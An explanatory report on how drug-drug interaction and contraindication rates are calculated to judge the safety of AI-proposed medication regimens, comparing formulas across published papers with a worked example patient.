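# Measuring the safety of AI-proposed medication regimens with drug interaction and contraindication rates

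## What is being checked when an AI proposes a set of drugs?

In medication recommendation, a computer model uses what a hospital knew about a patient at one visit to propose a regimen, the whole set of drugs for that visit. Researchers test these models on past records, so no patient takes the proposed drugs and nobody can observe whether they would have done harm. To judge safety, researchers look the drugs up in a knowledge resource, which can be a database, a collection of drug labels or a set of rules that lists known problems. Each match between the regimen and the resource is called a flag and indicates a possible problem.

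Each flag marks either a drug-drug interaction (DDI) or a contraindication. A DDI occurs when one drug changes the effect or toxicity of another taken with it. For example, warfarin slows blood clotting, and the liver gradually breaks it down. The antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows that breakdown, so a previously suitable dose of warfarin can cause bleeding. A contraindication is a condition or patient characteristic because of which clinicians should not use a drug, either at all or unless the benefit outweighs the risk. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood pressure drugs, occasionally cause angioedema, a sudden swelling of the face, tongue or throat that can block the airway. A patient who has had that reaction should not receive the ACE inhibitor lisinopril.

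An interaction check needs only the list of drugs, but a contraindication check also needs the data to include the relevant fact about the patient.

### An example patient

The worked examples from here on use the invented patient below. The right-hand column lists the regimen a model has proposed.

| Diagnosis or history | Proposed drug |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and stroke) | Warfarin |
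| Urinary infection | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| High cholesterol | Simvastatin |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | Amlodipine and lisinopril |
| Past angioedema from an ACE inhibitor | None |

Each drug in the table has a reason to be there, but problems arise when the drugs are combined. This is why Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*, object to systems that judge each drug separately and then pool the ones with high scores. The table gives no doses because most of the systems discussed here do not produce any.

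### From a hospital record to a list of codes

Most of this research uses two databases from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers patients who stayed in its critical care units between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019 (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*). For each visit, the records list the drugs that clinicians ordered, along with diagnoses and procedures as International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, such as I50.9 for unspecified heart failure. A model typically receives the diagnoses and procedures of the current visit and the diagnoses, procedures and drugs of earlier visits. The model doesn't see the current visit's drugs, which are used to check its answer. Papers call these drugs the ground truth, but this report calls them the recorded prescription.

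Older neural networks took in the codes as long rows of zeros and ones, but language models need text. *SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that receives a hospital patient's record through a fixed text template. The template gives the patient's age, gender, admission type and a few other personal details, then lists earlier intensive care visits with their drugs and the diagnoses and procedures of the current visit. It ends with the words "Then, the patient should be prescribed:". Several language-model "experts", each covering a medical specialty, propose drugs, and a further step merges and prunes their proposals. A final step looks up the remaining drugs in lists of interactions and contraindications, and a language model then keeps or removes each flagged drug in light of the patient's record.

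Codes often omit allergies, past history and home medications, which usually appear only in free-text notes, according to *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prescribing questions built from MIMIC-IV. The example patient's angioedema could easily be recorded only there. Zhao and colleagues tried to recover such facts by having GPT-3.5 condense each discharge summary into the present illness, past history, allergies and medications on admission. They separated out the discharge medications, which would have given away part of the answer. Even when an allergy is in the input, a model can still propose a drug that conflicts with it. In one *RxEval* case, GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a relative of heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85.4% of such allergy violations.

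The model's output must be comparable with the recorded prescription, which is difficult with free text. One model may write "Bactrim" and another "co-trimoxazole" for the same antibiotic, so somebody has to map the names to codes. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by fixing the list of possible answers in advance. Zhao and colleagues ask their model for a Yes or No on each candidate drug. Wang and colleagues have their model choose from a closed list of codes, and they discard any other code when scoring. As a result, a dangerous drug that is not on the list is discarded before anyone checks it.

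The codes come from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which sorts drugs into five levels. The counts below are from Wang and colleagues, and warfarin is the example.

| ATC level | Kind of group | Number of codes | Warfarin's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anatomical main group | 14 | B, blood and blood-forming organs |
| 2 | Therapeutic subgroup | 90 | B01, antithrombotic agents |
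| 3 | Pharmacological subgroup | 248 | B01A, antithrombotic agents |
| 4 | Chemical subgroup | 840 | B01AA, vitamin K antagonists |
| 5 | Chemical substance | 5,495 | B01AA03, warfarin |

Most benchmarks stop at level 3, where the code C03C covers furosemide, bumetanide and torsemide. Grouping these may matter little, since all three are strong diuretics. B01A is more of a problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, it covers both heparin and enoxaparin, although of the two only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment. It also covers warfarin. SafeRx-Agent works at level 4, which separates warfarin from the heparins, but heparin and enoxaparin still share a code, B01AB. Neither level records dose or route, even though methotrexate, for example, treats rheumatoid arthritis in low oral doses and is chemotherapy in high intravenous doses.

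The usual answer key also loses the timing of prescriptions, because it merges every drug that clinicians ordered during an admission into one set. Chen and colleagues compared the sets ordered at different moments within the same MIMIC-IV admission and found that they barely overlap. The average Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical sets, was 0.054. Two drugs in one recorded regimen may therefore come from different days of the stay, which matters a great deal for interactions because the patient may never have taken them together.

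Papers that test on MIMIC-III do not all use the same data. For *SafeDrug*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) kept only patients with more than one visit and ended with 14,995 visits, with an average of 11.4 drugs in each. Zhao and colleagues had 14,207 visits and an average of 23.4 drugs, while Wang and colleagues had 901 patients and an average of 5.4. Finer drug codes cannot explain the average of 5.4, because splitting a drug group can only add items to a regimen. The difference must come from which visits, orders and codes each team kept. Accuracy and safety scores from different MIMIC-III papers are therefore not directly comparable.

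### Scoring against the recorded prescription

Four measures of accuracy recur. Write M for the recorded set of drugs and P for the proposed set.

- Precision is the number of drugs in both sets divided by the number in P. It falls when the model adds drugs that the clinicians did not order.
- Recall is the number of drugs in both sets divided by the number in M. It falls when the model misses drugs that they did order.
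- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- Jaccard similarity is the number of drugs in both sets divided by the number in either.

Suppose the example patient's clinicians ordered warfarin, amlodipine, atorvastatin and cefalexin. The five-drug proposal shares two drugs with this list of four when drugs are matched by name. Precision is 2/5, or 0.40; recall is 2/4, or 0.50; F1 is 0.44; and Jaccard similarity is 2/7, or 0.29. At ATC level 4, simvastatin and atorvastatin have the same code, C10AA, and count as a match. The same proposal then has an overlap of three, precision of 0.60, recall of 0.75, F1 of 0.67 and Jaccard similarity of 0.50.

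For a single visit, F1 and Jaccard similarity always rise and fall together, since F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. Across many visits they can move in opposite directions, depending on how they are averaged. Yang and colleagues compute every measure for each visit and then average the results. Wang and colleagues do that for Jaccard similarity, but for precision, recall and F1 they first pool the drugs from all visits, which gives long regimens more weight. In one of their results, with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model on MIMIC-IV, switching on the final safety step lowered F1 from 0.414 to 0.393 but raised Jaccard similarity from 0.257 to 0.263, so whether the step reduced accuracy depends on the measure used.

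Agreement with clinicians is modest even for good systems. On MIMIC-III, the best Jaccard similarity that Fan and colleagues report is 0.48, for their own system. Some of the shortfall comes from clinically acceptable choices. Chen and colleagues observe that metoprolol and carvedilol are both acceptable for heart failure, but a model loses points if it picks the one the clinicians did not. They turned their benchmark into multiple-choice questions partly for this reason. The real prescriptions used as the answer key can also contain errors and biases, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

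For safety, the larger gap is that all four measures treat every wrong drug alike. In the example, lisinopril, which could close the patient's throat, lowers precision exactly as much as an unneeded vitamin tablet would. Interaction and contraindication rates are meant to fill this gap.

### How the interaction rate reached language models

Drug interactions were an early motivation for research on medication recommendation. In *LEAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave the risk of adverse interactions as one reason why it is difficult to prescribe for patients with several diseases. LEAP selects drugs one at a time, much as a language model generates words. GAMENet, from 2019, added the patient's earlier visits and a stored graph of interacting drugs. The survey *Knowledge-based Biomedical Data Science 2019* (2019) says the graph came from TWOSIDES, a database of drug pairs mined from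 side-effect reports, cut down to the 40 most severe interactions. Yang and colleagues used a similar extract for SafeDrug in 2021 and also made the interaction rate a training target. The user sets an acceptable rate, and when the proposed drugs exceed it, training puts more weight on avoiding interacting pairs. Yang and colleagues also reported the rate alongside Jaccard similarity and F1 in their results.

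Zhao and colleagues developed LAMO, the first language-model system discussed here, in response to over-prescribing by language models, but they scored it on accuracy alone and dropped the interaction rate. Fan and colleagues reported the rate again for FLAME, a language model that edits a drug list by adding and removing items. Training rewards FLAME for matching the recorded prescription and reduces the reward for interacting pairs, and Fan and colleagues use the resulting interaction rate as their measure of safety. They left LAMO out of that comparison because it has no setting for trading accuracy against interactions. SafeRx-Agent checks drugs after the model has proposed them, and its evaluation adds contraindication rates based on drug labels from openFDA, a public data service of the US Food and Drug Administration. Its interaction data still come from TWOSIDES, as FLAME's do. Work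 on other designs continues, and *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (November 2026) includes interaction control in its title.

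## How is an interaction rate calculated?

Every interaction rate starts from pairs of drugs. A regimen of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so the five drugs proposed for the example patient make ten. Suppose the knowledge resource lists three of them:

- warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause bleeding
- lisinopril and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can both raise the level of potassium in the blood
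- simvastatin and amlodipine, because amlodipine raises the level of simvastatin and with it the risk of muscle damage

Researchers then turn this count into a rate in different ways. The table shows four results for the same patient. The last row also uses the patient's recorded prescription, which had four drugs and therefore six pairs.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
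| Pairwise interaction rate | 3 flagged pairs / 10 proposed pairs | 0.30 | The share of proposed pairs that the resource lists |
| Flags per drug | 3 flagged pairs / 5 proposed drugs | 0.60 | The number of flagged pairs for each proposed drug |
| Any-flag rate | At least one flagged pair | 1 | The share of patients with one or more flagged pairs |
| Reference-normalised rate | 3 flagged pairs / 6 recorded pairs | 0.50 | Flagged pairs relative to the size of the clinicians' regimen |

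Several papers simply write "DDI rate" for whichever of these they use, so the name does not identify the formula.

### Flagged pairs out of all pairs

The conventional measure is the pairwise interaction rate. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single regimen of n drugs as the number of flagged pairs, each counted once, divided by the number of possible pairs, n(n − 1)/2. This is the chance that two drugs picked at random from the regimen are a flagged pair.

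A low interaction rate can still mean many flagged pairs in a large regimen. Agarwal and colleagues study how to choose drugs while limiting the interaction rate, and the strictest of their three main limits is 0.08. A regimen of 27 drugs, about the average in their study, has 351 pairs, so this limit allows up to 28 flagged pairs.

The rate moves in large steps when a regimen is short; with five drugs, it can only be a multiple of 0.10. Agarwal and colleagues round each limit to a whole number of pairs, so a limit of 0.08 would allow the example patient one flagged pair, for an actual rate of 0.10. They therefore report the rates they achieved alongside the limits they set. A regimen with a single drug has no pairs, so the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers have to decide whether to score the visit as 0 or leave it out.

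Small differences in notation can also change the rate. In the SafeDrug paper, Yang and colleagues print a formula that sums over every combination of two drugs in the regimen, without excluding a drug combined with itself. Read literally, the formula counts each pair of different drugs twice, which doesn't affect the rate because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. But it also adds each drug's pairing with itself to the bottom. The example patient's five drugs add five such self-pairs, which lower the rate from 0.30 to 6/25, or 0.24. For a regimen of 20 drugs, the self-pairs lower the rate by 5%. This may only be loose notation, but a team that programmed the formula as printed would get lower rates than a team that counted only pairs of different drugs.

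### Averaging visits or pooling pairs

As with the accuracy measures, researchers can either average each visit's rate or pool the visits and calculate a single rate. The pooled interaction rate is the number of flagged pairs across all visits divided by the total number of pairs.

These methods can rank two systems in opposite orders. In the invented example below, both systems propose four drugs at one visit and 20 at another, so the difference between them is not due to regimen size.

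| | Visit with 4 drugs (6 pairs) | Visit with 20 drugs (190 pairs) | Average of the two rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 flagged (0.50) | 10 flagged (0.05) | 0.28 | 13/196 = 0.07 |
| System B | 0 flagged (0.00) | 30 flagged (0.16) | 0.08 | 30/196 = 0.15 |

System B looks safer on the average, but System A looks safer on the pooled rate. The longer regimen dominates the pooled rate because it has five times as many drugs as the shorter one but about 32 times as many pairs. The contrast can be even larger in real data, where the longest prescription in Yang and colleagues' dataset has 65 drugs and therefore 2,080 pairs, about as many as 38 regimens of average length.

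Averaging suits a claim about the typical patient, since a few very long regimens cannot dominate the result. But it can favour a system that produces more flags in total, as it does here, where the favoured system produces 30 flags and the other produces 13.

Yang and colleagues combine the two methods. They pool each patient's visits into a single rate, but they do not state how they combine the rates across patients. If they average over patients, a patient with 29 visits, the most in their data, counts as much as one with two. Agarwal and colleagues state that they average Jaccard similarity across visits, but they do not say how they combine the interaction rates. The documentation of PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for machine learning on health data, lists four ways of averaging F1 and four for Jaccard similarity, but it gives no formula or averaging method for its "ddi" score.

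### Flagged pairs per drug

The interaction rate formula printed in *DNMDR* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a neural network that recommends drugs, has a different denominator. It divides the number of flagged pairs across all visits by the total number of drugs. The result can be greater than 1, so it is not a share. For a single regimen of n drugs, it equals the pairwise rate multiplied by (n − 1)/2, so the ratio between the two grows with the number of drugs.

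The results in the paper do not seem to come from this formula. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 0.0606 for regimens that average 19.5 drugs. If that is the number of flagged pairs per drug, as in the printed formula, each visit has only about 1.2 flagged pairs. If it is the share of all drug pairs that are flagged, each visit has about 11, and the printed formula would have given roughly 0.56.

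The pairwise reading is much more likely. Liu and colleagues put the interaction rate of the recorded prescriptions at about 8%, citing SafeDrug, where the figure is a pairwise rate. They also ran SafeDrug and obtained 0.0617, close to the 0.0589 that Yang and colleagues published. Their paper also prints the formulas for precision and recall the wrong way round, though this does not affect F1. A reader who programmed the printed interaction formula would get numbers about nine times too high and might conclude that the new system was far more dangerous than the old ones.

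### Patients with at least one flag

The any-flag rate is useful for estimating the share of patients for whom a pharmacist would have something to review. It is easy to explain, but it counts a patient with one flagged pair the same as a patient with 30. In the two-visit example, System A has an any-flag rate of 1 and System B has a rate of 0.5, even though System B produced more than twice as many flags.

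The any-flag rate also stops being informative when nearly every regimen has a flag. Agarwal and colleagues note that a typical regimen in their data contains dozens of flagged pairs. The any-flag rate there would be close to 1 for almost any system, even one that had removed half of the flags.

### Dividing by the pairs in the recorded prescription

For SafeRx-Agent, Wang and colleagues wanted a rate that a system could not lower by adding many harmless drugs. They therefore take the denominator from the clinicians' regimen. If F is the number of flagged pairs in the proposed regimen and m is the number of drugs in the recorded prescription, the score for one visit is:

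min( F / max( m(m − 1)/2, 1 ), 1 )

The inner max(…, 1) prevents division by zero when the clinicians ordered only one drug, and the outer min(…, 1) caps the score at 1. Wang and colleagues then average the scores over all visits.

The rate divides the number of flagged pairs in the proposed regimen by the number of possible pairs in the clinicians' regimen, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that half the pairs in either regimen interact. The example patient's score is 0.50 because the proposal has three flagged pairs and the clinicians ordered four drugs, which make six pairs. If the clinicians had ordered only three drugs, which make three pairs, the same proposal would have scored 1. If they had ordered two, the fraction would have been 3/1, which the cap reduces to 1.

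Wang and colleagues added the cap so that a few visits with very many flags would not dominate the average, but it also removes differences above the cap. If the recorded prescription has five drugs and therefore ten pairs, a proposal with 12 flagged pairs and a proposal with 40 both score 1. This affects their results because the recorded prescriptions in their MIMIC-III data are so short. When they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly, it proposed 17.3 drugs on average and scored 0.988. A setup with a single generalist agent proposed 15.2 drugs and scored 0.989. Both scores are too close to the maximum to tell which setup produced more flags.

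### Which formula did SafeRx-Agent's evaluation use?

Wang and colleagues define this score in two incompatible ways. In the caption of their safety table, they describe the binary interaction score as the fraction of cases with at least one interaction, which is the any-flag rate. In the appendix, they define it with the reference-normalised formula above, and in the main text they also describe it as normalised by the recorded prescription. The paper links to no code that could show which definition they used.

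The published numbers are good evidence against the caption, which describes both the interaction score and the contraindication score as shares of cases. The MIMIC-III test set has 901 patients, so the smallest possible share above zero is 1/901, or 0.0011. The table contains a contraindication score of 0.0004, so that column cannot be a share of patients. The interaction column probably isn't one either, because the caption and the appendix each describe the two scores in the same way.

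The results for SafeRx-Agent with the Qwen3-32B model on MIMIC-IV, after the safety step, fit neither definition. The table also has a weighted interaction score, in which each flagged pair counts for between 0 and 1 depending on how often the source data report it. This score can't be higher than the binary score, which counts every flagged pair as 1. But in this row the weighted score is 0.376 and the binary score is 0.359, so at least one of them must be a mistake or come from a different calculation.

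The main safety result means different things under the two definitions. With GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-IV, the safety step lowered the binary score from 0.534 to 0.282. Under the caption's definition, about 400 fewer of the 1,586 patients would have a flagged pair. Under the appendix's definition, every patient who had a flagged pair before the step could still have one afterwards. For example, if clinicians ordered ten drugs for a patient, making 45 pairs, a fall from 24 flagged pairs to 13 would lower that patient's score from 0.53 to 0.29, but the any-flag result would be 1 both times.

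The definition also determines which scores readers can compare with those in other papers. When the formula in the appendix is applied to the recorded prescriptions themselves, both regimens are the same and the score becomes an ordinary pairwise rate. The recorded prescriptions score 0.246 on MIMIC-III and 0.301 on MIMIC-IV. If the appendix is right, readers can compare these scores with the pairwise rate of 0.081 that Yang and colleagues report for recorded prescriptions, although the lists of interactions and the drug codes differ. Readers cannot compare the AI systems' scores with pairwise rates, because the denominator comes from the recorded regimen instead of the one the AI proposed.

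### What a paper must state

A correct formula alone is not enough to reproduce a rate. Yang and colleagues keep two versions of the SafeDrug code online. The archived version gives the published rate of 0.0589. The newer one gets the drugs' chemical structures in a different way, because the original script stopped working when the DrugBank website changed. It also processes the data slightly differently and ends up with 112 drug codes instead of 131. A user who ran the newer version got 0.0607 or 0.0632, depending on one training setting.

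These differences are several times larger than the published margin of ±0.0005, which only accounts for variation from resampling the test data. They are also large enough to change a ranking. DNMDR's rate of 0.0606 is lower than the 0.0617 that Liu and colleagues got when they ran SafeDrug, but higher than the 0.0589 in the original SafeDrug paper.

The table below compares what four papers report.

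| | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drug codes | 131 | 131 | 151 | 185 (MIMIC-III), 274 (MIMIC-IV) |
| Flagged pairs in the list | 448 | 448 | 1,425 | Not stated |
| Denominator as printed | All pairs, with self-pairs | All drugs | All pairs | Recorded pairs |
| Combining visits | Pooled for each patient, then not stated | Pooled | Not stated | Averaged |

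For another team to reproduce a rate from the same regimens, a paper needs to state:

- **The drug codes and their ATC level.** At level 4, simvastatin and atorvastatin share a code, so a flag for simvastatin with amlodipine also applies to atorvastatin with amlodipine. The example patient's recorded prescription would then have a flagged pair of its own.
- **The list of flagged pairs,** including its source, version and any filtering. The number of pairs is useful too. Two codes picked at random form a flagged pair about 5% of the time in Yang and colleagues' list and about 13% of the time in Agarwal and colleagues' list, so a rate of 0.10 is high by one standard and low by the other.
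- **The treatment of missing pairs.** Wang and colleagues count any pair outside their data as safe and say that their rates are therefore lower bounds.
- **The complete formula,** including self-pairs, any cap or weights, and the score for a regimen with fewer than two drugs.
- **The method of combining visits and patients.**
- **The average set size and the rate for the recorded prescriptions,** calculated with the same formula.

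The most helpful step would be to publish the numbers of proposed drugs and flagged pairs for each visit alongside the code. With the size of the recorded prescription as well, readers could calculate all four unweighted rates without guessing which one was used.

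## How is a contraindication rate calculated?

A contraindication check needs a knowledge resource that links drugs to conditions in a form that a program can look up. Calculating a rate takes four steps:

1. Extract the contraindications from a source such as drug labels.
2. Translate each one into the diagnosis codes that hospitals use.
3. Look for these codes in the record of a patient for whom the model proposed the drug.
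4. Divide the number of matches by the number of drugs, drug-diagnosis combinations or patients.

### From drug labels to diagnosis codes

For SafeRx-Agent, Wang and colleagues started with the openFDA collection of US drug labels as of 4 March 2026. A label record can have a free-text section on contraindications and one or more codes from RxNorm, a US naming system for drugs. The team excluded most of the records.

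| Stage | Label records |
|---|---|
| Removed for lack of an RxNorm code | 193,958 |
| Removed for lack of a contraindications section | 27,769 |
| Removed for having several RxNorm codes | 11,152 |
| Left with a single RxNorm code | 22,382 |
| Left after keeping one record per code | 2,765 |
| Matched to at least one ATC level 4 group | 2,136 |

The final records cover 400 of the 840 groups at ATC level 4. Any drug outside those 400 groups can never produce a flag.

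Some of the removals probably lost good data. RxNorm gives each strength of a tablet its own code, so a label that covers several strengths of lisinopril has several codes. Wang and colleagues dropped labels with several codes to avoid ambiguous matches, so lisinopril stays in their data only if another label covers a single strength. When several records had the same code, they kept the one with the longest contraindications text, which may be out of date. For example, in 2021 the FDA asked manufacturers to stop listing pregnancy as a blanket contraindication for statins, so an older statin label can have longer contraindications text than a current one.

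Wang and colleagues describe how they matched labels to drug codes, but not how they did the second and hardest step, turning the label text into diagnosis codes. According to its label, lisinopril is contraindicated in patients who have had angioedema from an ACE inhibitor, in patients with hereditary angioedema, and in combination with aliskiren in patients with diabetes. Hereditary angioedema has a diagnosis code, but a past reaction to an ACE inhibitor has no code of its own, and the aliskiren rule involves a second drug as well as a diagnosis. A pharmacist, a text-matching program and a language model could each turn this label into a different list of codes.

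A sample flag in SafeRx-Agent's prompt shows how a reasonable link between a drug and a diagnosis can flag appropriate treatment. It pairs the drug group A02BB with the diagnosis O80, a normal full-term delivery. A02BB includes misoprostol, which protects the stomach from anti-inflammatory painkillers. Pregnant women should not take it for that purpose, but obstetricians also use it to induce labour and to treat bleeding after birth, so the flagged drug could be part of the woman's care.

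### From flags to a rate

If all five diagnoses and past events in the example patient's table have codes, the only match is between lisinopril and the past angioedema. This one match gives four different rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged drug-diagnosis combinations | 1 / (5 proposed drugs × 5 diagnoses) | 0.04 |
| Flagged drugs | 1 / 5 proposed drugs | 0.20 |
| Any-flag rate | 1 / 1 patient | 1 |
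| Reference-normalised rate | 1 / (4 recorded drugs × 5 diagnoses) | 0.05 |

Wang and colleagues use the reference-normalised version. If C is the number of flagged drug-diagnosis combinations in the proposed regimen, m is the number of drugs in the recorded prescription and d is the number of diagnoses, the score for one visit is:

min( C / max( m × d, 1 ), 1 )

They then average the scores over all visits. As with their interaction score, a system cannot lower the result by adding harmless drugs, but the hospital can lower it by recording more diagnoses. If coders added 15 unrelated diagnoses to the example patient's record, the score would fall from 1/20 to 1/80, or 0.0125, although lisinopril would be just as dangerous. The score can also rise when a hospital records one illness under two related codes, because a single unsuitable drug can then produce two flags.

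### Why are the published rates so small?

Clinicians' recorded prescriptions have contraindication rates of 0.43% on MIMIC-IV and 0.23% on MIMIC-III. These rates cannot be shares of patients, despite the safety table's caption, so they do not show that clinicians almost never prescribe a contraindicated drug.

Under the formula, 0.43% is roughly the share of drug-diagnosis combinations that the resource lists, and each patient has many combinations. The recorded prescriptions average 9.17 drugs. Wang and colleagues do not give the average number of diagnoses, but if it were 15, a typical patient would have about 138 combinations. A rate of 0.43% would then mean around 0.6 flags per patient, or more than 900 in the whole test set.

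With GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-IV, SafeRx-Agent's safety step lowered the score from 0.78% to 0.28%. By the same conversion, this drop of half a percentage point could mean a fall from about 1.1 flags per patient to 0.4.

Broader drug groups raise the rate. When Wang and colleagues used ATC level 3 to recalculate the scores for the recorded prescriptions, the rates rose to 1.06% on MIMIC-IV and 0.57% on MIMIC-III. They describe these rates as overestimates. For example, the heart drugs propranolol and metoprolol share a code at level 3 but not at level 4. At level 3, metoprolol would be flagged for asthma because propranolol is, although metoprolol's US label lists asthma only as a warning. Some level 4 flags are probably wrong too, since different drugs such as heparin and enoxaparin still share a code.

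### What diagnosis codes leave out

Gaps in the diagnosis codes affect many kinds of contraindication.

| Patient fact | Example of a drug to avoid | What the diagnosis codes can show |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Amoxicillin after a severe penicillin reaction | A penicillin allergy, if coders entered it |
| Past reaction | Lisinopril after angioedema from an ACE inhibitor | At most, an allergy to "other drugs" |
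| Pregnancy | Warfarin, for most pregnant women | Usually a maternity stay, less reliably an early pregnancy |
| Kidney function | Metformin when filtration is very low | Perhaps the stage of chronic disease, but not today's filtration rate |
| Laboratory value | Spironolactone when potassium is high | That potassium was high, but not how high or when |

If the example patient's angioedema appears only in the free-text notes, the program finds four diagnoses and no matches, so all four rates fall to zero and lisinopril passes the check. The scoring treats a missing fact as proof that the patient does not have the problem.

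Codes can also cause false flags because hospitals assign them after discharge, largely for billing. If a patient bleeds while taking warfarin, the record for that stay will contain a code for bleeding. A program that ignores timing may then flag warfarin as contraindicated, although the bleeding began after the patient started taking it. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether their check includes diagnoses from previous visits, where a code for past angioedema would most likely be.

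Some resources avoid part of the translation problem by basing their rules on simpler facts. South Korea's Drug Utilization Review publishes lists of drugs to avoid at certain ages, during pregnancy or in combination with other drugs. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) turned these lists into questions, such as whether a young child can take a named tablet. GPT-4o mini answered 49% to 57% of the questions correctly from memory, depending on the type of rule, and 87% to 94% when the system retrieved the relevant entries. A check of real prescriptions would still need the patient's age or pregnancy status from the record.

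### Absolute and relative contraindications

An absolute contraindication rules a drug out altogether, as past angioedema does for lisinopril. A large enough benefit can outweigh a relative contraindication. For instance, a cardiologist may reasonably give metoprolol to someone with mild asthma who has had a heart attack, and watch their breathing.

A binary rate does not distinguish between kinds of contraindication. The Korean lists put pregnancy contraindications into two grades, but Bang and colleagues treated both as contraindications. SafeRx-Agent's safety step prompts the language model to remove a contraindicated drug unless the patient was already taking it and the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. If the model keeps a drug under this exception, the flag still counts toward the score.

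The source largely determines which kind of contraindication is counted. FDA rules reserve the contraindications section of a label for situations where the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Most relative contraindications are in the warnings and precautions section, which Wang and colleagues did not use. Their rate therefore leaves out many cases where a doctor must weigh benefit against risk, which is another reason it is low.

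### Prescribing criteria for older adults

Expert panels also publish explicit prescribing criteria, which list drugs that are usually a poor choice for older people, either in general or in specific circumstances. Many of these criteria describe relative contraindications that drug labels omit or mention only as warnings. Researchers use the criteria to audit regimens proposed by AI.

The best-known US list is the Beers Criteria. The physician Mark Beers and his colleagues developed it in 1991 for nursing home residents, and it now applies to adults aged 65 and over, except in hospice and end-of-life care. The American Geriatrics Society's expert panel (2023), in *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®*, sorts the rules into five groups:

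- drugs to avoid in most older adults
- drugs to avoid in patients with certain diseases
- drugs to use with caution
- drug combinations to avoid
- drugs whose dose depends on kidney function

If the example patient were 78, the Beers criteria would flag warfarin itself, because they advise against starting it for most cases of atrial fibrillation when newer anticoagulants are an option. They would also flag the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but not lisinopril, because they have no rule about past angioedema. A label check and a Beers check of the same regimen can therefore flag entirely different drugs.

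The 2023 edition was still the latest full version in January 2026, according to teaching slides by Firebaugh (2026), *Medications-Beers Criteria*. The pharmacy company PharMerica says in *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* that an update is due in 2026. In 2025, the society announced a list of safer treatments to replace some of the drugs in *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing*.

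The main European list is STOPP/START. STOPP covers drugs that doctors should consider stopping, and START covers useful drugs that they may have left out. For version 3, described in *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (2023), O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues asked a panel of European experts to vote on proposed rules. After four rounds, the panel agreed on 133 STOPP rules and 57 START rules, two-thirds more in total than in the 2015 version. The START rules cover errors that contraindication rates don't measure, because a regimen isn't flagged for leaving out an essential drug.

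Both lists are difficult to turn into an automatic score. The American Geriatrics Society's panel calls its criteria "a blunt instrument" and notes that some rules are hard to apply when electronic data lack diagnoses, the purpose of a prescription or kidney function. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025), by a team at Yale, measured this difficulty. Seven clinicians rated 180 rules from Beers, STOPP and a shorter emergency-medicine list for clinical risk and for how easily a computer could check them against a record. The team kept the best 81, which included 62.5% of the Beers rules and 45.9% of the STOPP rules. One difficult rule covers statins for people aged 85 or over with "established frailty" and a life expectancy of less than three years, because the record has no simple entry for frailty or life expectancy.

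The Yale team then had GPT-4o apply the 81 rules to 626 drugs taken by 92 emergency patients, using notes as well as structured data. The model was right 83% of the time when it found that a rule might concern a drug, but only 47% of the time when it went on to recommend stopping the drug. Complicated conditions and exceptions in the rules accounted for 54.5% of its errors, and unclear or missing information for 39.3%. In one case it recommended stopping an antidepressant that can disturb the heart rhythm, although the record had no electrocardiogram to show a problem. An automatic score based on these rules could easily make the same mistakes.

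### Choosing the safe drug in RxSafeBench

Researchers can instead build the problem into a test case, so that they know in advance which fact should change the prescription. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 2,443 simulated consultations, of which 1,063 involve a contraindication and 1,380 a drug interaction.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues collected 6,725 contraindications, 28,781 interactions and 14,906 links between drugs and their uses from medical websites. A language model then wrote conversations between a doctor and a patient, each containing one of these contraindications or interactions. GPT-4 scored about 6,000 of these cases for realism, quality of dialogue and choice of drugs, and the team kept the two best for each medical use.

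After reading the conversation, the model under test chooses from three drugs. One is unrelated to the patient's symptoms, another treats them but is unsafe for this patient, and the third treats them safely. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct on contraindications (%) | Correct on interactions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 37.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.2 | 28.4 |
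| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 | 30.4 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.8 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3 | 38.1 |
| Average | 44.2 | 28.2 |

The paper reports 43.3% for Llama-3.1-405B on contraindications in its text but 46.0% in its results table. All eight models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

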